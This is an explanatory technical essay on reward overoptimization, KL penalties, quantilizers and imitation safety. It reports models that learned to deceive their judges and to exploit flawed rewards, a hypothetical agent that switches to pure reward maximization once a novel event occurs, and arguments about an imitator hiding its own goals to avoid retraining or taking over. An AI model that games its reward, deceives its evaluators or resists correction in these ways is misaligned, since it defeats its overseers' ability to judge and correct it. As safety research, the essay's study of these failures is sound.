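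A reward that encodes the demonstrator's usual route can fail in the same way. Suppose the courier's learned reward gives 100 points for a delivery and subtracts one per minute, but also adds two points for each minute on the bridge, because time on the bridge usually came before a delivery. Driving back and forth across the bridge then earns one point per minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, while a prompt delivery earns about 90 and ends the task. The problem comes from giving positive rewards for being where the demonstrator used to be. A reward made only of log probabilities wouldn't encourage this, because log probabilities are never positive.

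### How soon the turn comes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimization continues. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, took the place of people. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score R. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the results:

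Best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gains are larger when α is higher and erode sooner when β is higher. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

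Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward keeps rising at half the rate of the proxy score.

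The amount of comparison data also limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws rises above the average only as √(2 log n). If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by just 38%. The useful amount of optimization K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold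 reward closely followed √(log M).

Some language models that serve as judges reason before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, then trained language models to score highly with the smaller judges. With larger non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and started falling later, but every model trained with one ended up exploiting it.

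Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because the gold score kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read the answers of one model trained this way and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. It also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark, where it outscored much stronger models in creative writing. A rising gold score is therefore reassuring only if the gold judge can withstand the same optimization.

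*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning judges and direct-answer judges on creative writing, using a gold judge trained on Reddit votes. Reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but direct-answer judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, with an average gap of 126 Elo points across all eight. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later one that was 82.3% accurate. This supports the view in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) that one should judge a reward model by the policy it produces, and not only by its prediction error.

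The advantage of direct answers is uncertain. The two kinds of judge were trained differently. The gold judge also answered directly, so its scores may have favored judges of the same kind. Another language model chose the stories from direct-answer training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle this. In one setting, 94% of those stories began with the same line.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges that kept the gold score rising had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, models exploited those judges too, so reasoning by itself does not reliably delay the point where the gold score starts to fall. Larger judges generally helped in both studies, and larger direct-answer judges kept helping even when they were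 bigger than the model they trained.

### What would make maximization safe

One sufficient condition is that the data cover the behavior the optimizer will reach. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), cautious methods need data that cover one good policy, while methods such as DPO need data that cover all policies. Full coverage is realistic for a courier with ten possible routes, but not for a language model, where small changes to token probabilities compound. If training raises the log probability of each token in a 100-token answer by 0.1, the whole answer becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely.

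Another sufficient condition is a limit on the largest error. Suppose the learned reward for a complete attempt is never wrong by more than δ. The policy with the highest learned reward then has a regret of at most 2δ, because the learned reward can overrate that policy by at most δ and underrate the best policy by at most δ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise bounds the regret of best-of-N sampling by an amount that grows with the reward model's largest error.

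Such a guarantee is realistic when a program can check every outcome exactly. Ordinary testing can't provide it for a neural network that scores essays, since 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing a flaw that affects one essay in 10,000. Deliberate searches find flaws faster, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist.

Limiting optimization, by stopping early or adding a KL penalty, is much easier. But developers need to know roughly when further optimization starts to make results worse, and the training reward keeps rising past that point. To find it, they need occasional judgments from people or from a check that the agent isn't being trained to satisfy. This is realistic when those judgments are reliable, but it gives up any improvements that further optimization could have found.

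In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that limits become essential as agents grow more capable. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and calculate how much information a learned reward must contain about the true one to keep an extremely capable agent safe. Suppose safety requires a true reward of 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome. Their formula then gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, or as many yes-or-no comparisons.

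That is a lot of data but not an impossible amount. The warning rests on a further argument that the complexity of real outcomes would make the requirement astronomically higher. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent. Human preferences probably have more structure, which would let a learner generalize further. A companion theorem proves that some rewards with very little information can be useful under the right limit on optimization, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a reward or limit.

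Developers can also correct the reward by repeatedly retraining the reward model on judgments of the agent's latest behavior. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaks for a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. Both estimates assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

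*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the approach and found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds, but the gains became smaller. Restarting from the original model each round was robust, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Continued correction is realistic for chatbots and other products whose mistakes people can notice and reverse. It offers little protection if the agent has learned to fool the judge or if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

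### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even when the reward is correct, a policy may learn to pursue something that coincided with the goal during training, rather than the goal itself. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*.

Suppose the bridge is closed on one training morning in 1,000, and the reward correctly gives 84 points for the detour and 70 for driving to the barrier. A policy that always takes Bridge Road loses 14 points on that morning, but only 0.014 points on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.1 points of the best possible, it may produce this policy, which follows the courier's habit even though the reward does not encode it.

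*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward permits such failures, because real training finds only approximately optimal policies. It also proves that a policy avoids them if its largest expected regret across the training environments is close to the lowest achievable. By that standard, the 14 points count in full however rarely the bridge closes, so the policy has to learn the detour. But the training environments must include the closed bridge, so someone has to think of it in advance.

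## Does keeping an agent close to familiar behavior make optimization safe?

Keeping an agent close to familiar behavior limits the damage a flawed reward can do, but it guarantees safety only under conditions that are hard to meet. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, but a large enough error in the reward can outweigh the penalty. Stricter limits protect better against such errors but leave the agent less room to improve on human performance.

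### A goal score plus a typicality score

To train a language model on a learned reward r, developers usually look for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token in proportion to log π − log π_ref.

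The best policy, stated earlier for DPO, follows from writing out the divergence and putting everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which sums to 1. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and its logarithm is

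log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The first term on the right is a typicality score, and the second is a goal score to the extent that r captures the goal. A large β gives nearly exact imitation, and a small β gives nearly pure maximization of r. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, an error in the reward is false evidence, and the prior no longer protects the agent once that evidence outweighs it.

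The undelivered parcel from the previous section shows how abruptly that can happen. The reward model scores this one-in-10,000 fault 0.1 points above an ordinary delivery, so the penalized policy multiplies the fault's odds by exp(0.1/β).

| Weight of the penalty, β | Share of parcels left in the van |
|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.005 | Over 99.9% |

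Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a rare fault into the usual outcome. Developers who don't know about the flaw can't calculate the value of β at which this change happens.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty rules out any answer with zero probability under the reference policy, but that language models usually give every token some probability. A terrible answer is then extremely improbable under the reference policy, but still possible.

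### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a reference policy, however high its reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The agent ranks actions by learned reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and picks among those at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. It imitates the reference policy when q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, picks the highest-scoring action that the policy ever takes.

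The safety guarantee has a short proof. The kept actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets less than that.) All other actions drop to zero. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm from an action, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

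Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference behavior. Suppose a serious accident counts as a harm of 1 and couriers have one on 0.1% of their trips, so their expected harm is 0.001 per trip. A quantilizer with q = 1% then has an expected harm of at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only if every accident falls among the top 1% of trips by reward, which could happen if the reward favored speed and all the accidents came from speeding. If accidents were unrelated to the reward, the expected harm would stay at 0.001.

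No other policy with the same guarantee gets more learned reward than the quantilizer. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under familiar behavior, all of the hidden harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Among policies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer gets the most learned reward because it puts as much probability as possible on the best-scoring actions.

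A limit on KL divergence is much looser. A 1% quantilizer's divergence from its reference is at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The quantilizer would leave at most 1% of parcels in the van, but another agent limited to the same 4.6 nats could leave 57% there, because KL divergence is an average and the agent can concentrate all of its divergence on one action.

For single answers, best-of-N sampling gives a similar guarantee. Keeping the best of 100 attempts can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. Long tasks are harder to make safe, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A possible reason is that the bound loosens with each separate decision. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 50%, each can double an action's probability, so a particular sequence of actions can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.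 Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a good model of how likely people are to carry out each plan. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward leaves out only harms, or at most benefits of limited size. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose 1% of a person's actions do 100 points of good that the reward doesn't count, and another 1% do 100 points of uncounted harm. On average, the good and harm cancel out. But if the harmful actions have the highest learned reward, a 1% quantilizer takes only those.

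Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks and did badly at the real aim. Quantilizers did better. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One difficulty is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only about 38.

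**The short-description objection.** Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just a strong optimizer with a limit on the length of its plans. Suppose the reference behavior consists of random strategies, written as strings of random bits. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up about one in 2^n of them, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. The comparison also holds in the other direction. In a numbered list of random strategies, one from the top 2^−n should appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries, and writing down its number takes only about n bits. An optimizer limited to slightly more than n bits can therefore match the quantilizer. If some dangerous plan has a short description, such as "write a program that finds the best plan and run it", neither quantilizing nor limiting plan length prevents it.

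This is a sound objection to quantilizing random strategies, but Taylor's proposal allows human behavior as the reference. The agent then chooses among things a person might do, and with q = 1% it has fewer than seven bits of choice, roughly enough to pick the best of 100 human attempts. A plan with a short description can still be one that hardly anyone would carry out. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer avoids building a maximizer to do its work if people rarely do so.

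The objection applies again when q is tiny. Carey notes that a language model answering a prompt resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. For a long and unusual prompt, q is so small that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### When a small divergence buys unlimited reward

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has rare but enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. When the errors cause the heavy tail and real usefulness is light-tailed, such policies are no more useful than the reference policy.

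The proof depends on the price of a rare action. If the reference policy takes an action with probability p, and the agent takes it with a small but much larger probability α, the divergence is approximately

α log(α/p)

Suppose the agent finds an exploit worth X points. To raise its average reward by about one point, it has to use the exploit once in every X attempts. The table compares a heavy tail, where p is 1/X³, with a light tail, where p is e^−X. The divergences in the table are exact, so they also account for the slightly lower probability of all other behavior.

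| Exploit's reward, X | How often the agent uses it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, bigger exploits incur a smaller penalty for the same gain. An agent that uses the 1,000-point exploit behaves like the reference policy 999 times in 1,000, so its real usefulness hardly changes. The formula for π* also fails, because exp(X/β) grows faster than 1/X³ shrinks and Z is infinite. There is no best policy, since the agent can always gain by finding a larger exploit. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it uses the reward only to rank actions, so a 1,000-point exploit gets no more probability than an action that barely makes the cutoff.

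By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, though. They describe a case in which the reward is right on average at every level of usefulness, but has errors only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so strong optimization does not increase usefulness.

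They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could make an action over 600,000 times as likely. The models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so the result doesn't exclude heavy tails in other reward models.

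Overoptimization still occurs with these rewards, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on usefulness. Developers could remove heavy tails by capping the reward. But if real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as profits and losses are for a stock-trading agent, a cap makes the agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When the reference is a learned predictor

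So far, the reference policy has been the trusted behavior itself, but in practice it is a model trained to predict that behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make the penalty ineffective even if the predictor is ideal.

Their argument is that an agent can stay close to a good predictor of a person, as measured by KL divergence, without staying close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and a predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The predictor is still good, since the divergence from the person to the predictor is only 0.01 nats. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time matches the predictor exactly and receives no penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

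An ideal predictor has to leave such gaps wherever it lacks data. Suppose it has learned from the courier's deliveries over a year with no February 29. It assigns a prior probability to every possible rule for the courier's behavior, and each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves that probability. One rule is "deliver as the courier does". Another is "deliver as the courier does until February 29, then scan every parcel and leave it in the van". Both fit the record. If the exception adds 20 bits, the predictor rates the second rule about a millionth as likely as the first.

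Behavior sampled from this predictor would almost never follow the second rule, but a reinforcement learning agent can search for behavior that does. When February 29 arrives, the agent switches to the second rule and incurs a penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The penalty applies only once, because after a few undelivered parcels the predictor also assigns a high probability to the next one staying in the van.

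Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, in which the exception is "once this event has happened, maximize the reward". The exception is short even if the resulting behavior is very complicated, because it only has to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. The length of that description therefore limits the penalty for near-maximal reward, whatever the trusted person is like. If the reward is flawed, getting near-maximal reward may be what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

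More training data helps very little. It makes a simple event less likely to be new, but the agent can wait for one that is. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the experiment capped the agent's total divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation, instead of penalizing divergence.

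With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, apparently more than the agent could reliably get by talking. The first few empty lines used most of the agent's budget, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence but couldn't maintain it as consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

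A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behavior that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

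The experiment confirms that an agent can adopt simple, inhuman behavior with little penalty for departing from familiar behavior, but it does not confirm that the penalty is small because the predictor is justifiably uncertain about new situations. Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2 that language models tend to continue any repetition, and that flaw alone could keep the penalty for continued silence small. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to test the theory directly.

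**A predictor that asks for help.** They propose a more cautious reference as a remedy. It keeps every rule that remains plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those rules assigns to it. If one plausible rule gives an action a 30% probability and another gives it zero, the action gets zero. As long as the true rule is among those kept, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted person would give it. An agent's divergence from this reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the person.

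When the rules disagree, the probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. The chance of asking falls toward zero over time, though the total number of requests has no limit in the theory. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute this reference for a realistic model. Comparing several trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same plausible rule.

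### Is pure imitation safe?

If optimization turns a predictor's small errors into large ones, a developer could leave it out and train an agent only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control. An imitator that gained control and accepted extinction would be imitating people very badly, which training discourages.

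This fits the argument about learned predictors, which has the same lead author. A predictor may give a disastrous act a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that only samples from the predictor will almost never perform the act, but an agent that seeks reward may perform it every time.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, most of them based on the idea that an imitator could come to contain something that isn't imitating. One is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt it. They answer that the rule has to fit all the data, and that people's efforts, even very careful ones, look nothing like those of an agent that would take over the world to ensure success.

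Another objection is that an imitator of human writing might continue a story about an AI that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the story's human author wouldn't know how to carry out a takeover, so an accurate imitation would describe one without containing a plan that works. A related worry is that imitating human planning requires a planner inside the network. They respond that such a planner computes what a person would plan, and nothing carries out its plans unless the imitator outputs them as actions.

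The hardest objection to dismiss is that a network might develop its own goals and imitate people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a network would need one part to predict what a person would do and another part, containing the goals, that only approved the result. Training, they say, would tend to weaken or repurpose the second part because it contributed nothing. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, and they offer no experiments.

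Other critics point out that nobody has ever been in a position to take over the world, so human history doesn't show what people would do with that chance. Some would probably seize power, even if few would want extinction. An imitator would have to reach that position first, but a million fast copies of it may have opportunities that no human had. Less extreme harms also increase with the number of decisions. If people make a disastrous decision one time in a million, a perfect imitator that makes a billion decisions will cause about a thousand disasters.

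Pure imitation gives up a lot of capability. An imitator can work faster than people, run in many copies, and avoid some random mistakes by choosing common actions, but it is unlikely to produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37 or an algorithm that most specialists thought impossible. People also learn new skills over months on a job. If an imitator uses another learning method to do this, the argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover that method. Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman performance" even when their cautious reference policy is combined with reinforcement learning.

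### What current training does

Developers who want models to surpass their training data have a reason to weaken the KL penalty, and recent research shows the drawback of keeping it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as now the main way to improve language models' reasoning. The paper treats the KL penalty as a design choice in such training, meant to prevent overoptimization, language drift and the loss of earlier skills.

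*CARE-RFT* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty. Models trained without it improved more on a set of math problems but lost more of their factual accuracy and calibration. The paper attributes the smaller math gains under the penalty to its growing without limit as a token's reference probability approaches zero, which blocks new ways of reasoning along with errors.

A penalty can also remain in the formula while losing most of its effect. *ARMOR* (2026) reset the reference to the best model so far, and describes this as in line with practice in long training runs. Suppose each round of training reaches the optimum for the same reward and then becomes the next reference. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds

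π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the policy that a single round would reach with a penalty of β/k. In the parcel example with β = 0.1, one round leaves 0.03% of parcels in the van and ten rounds leave 69%, although each round's policy stays close to the previous one. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the drift would be slower, but the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original reference.

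*ARMOR* also found that the usual penalty does little to preserve variety. It penalizes a model for writing things the reference wouldn't write, but not for abandoning things the reference would. If the reference uses ten methods equally often, a model that uses only one of them has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, for a whole answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a collapse under majority-vote rewards that also incurs little penalty. Because only the final answer counts, a model can leave its reasoning almost unchanged and give the same answer to every problem. If the reference would have given that answer 1% of the time, the change adds 4.6 nats of divergence, or less than 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens of reasoning.

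These studies compare training methods, so they don't show how far the leading labs' released models have moved from their references. To show this, a lab would have to report its model's total divergence from the original reference, across every reset.
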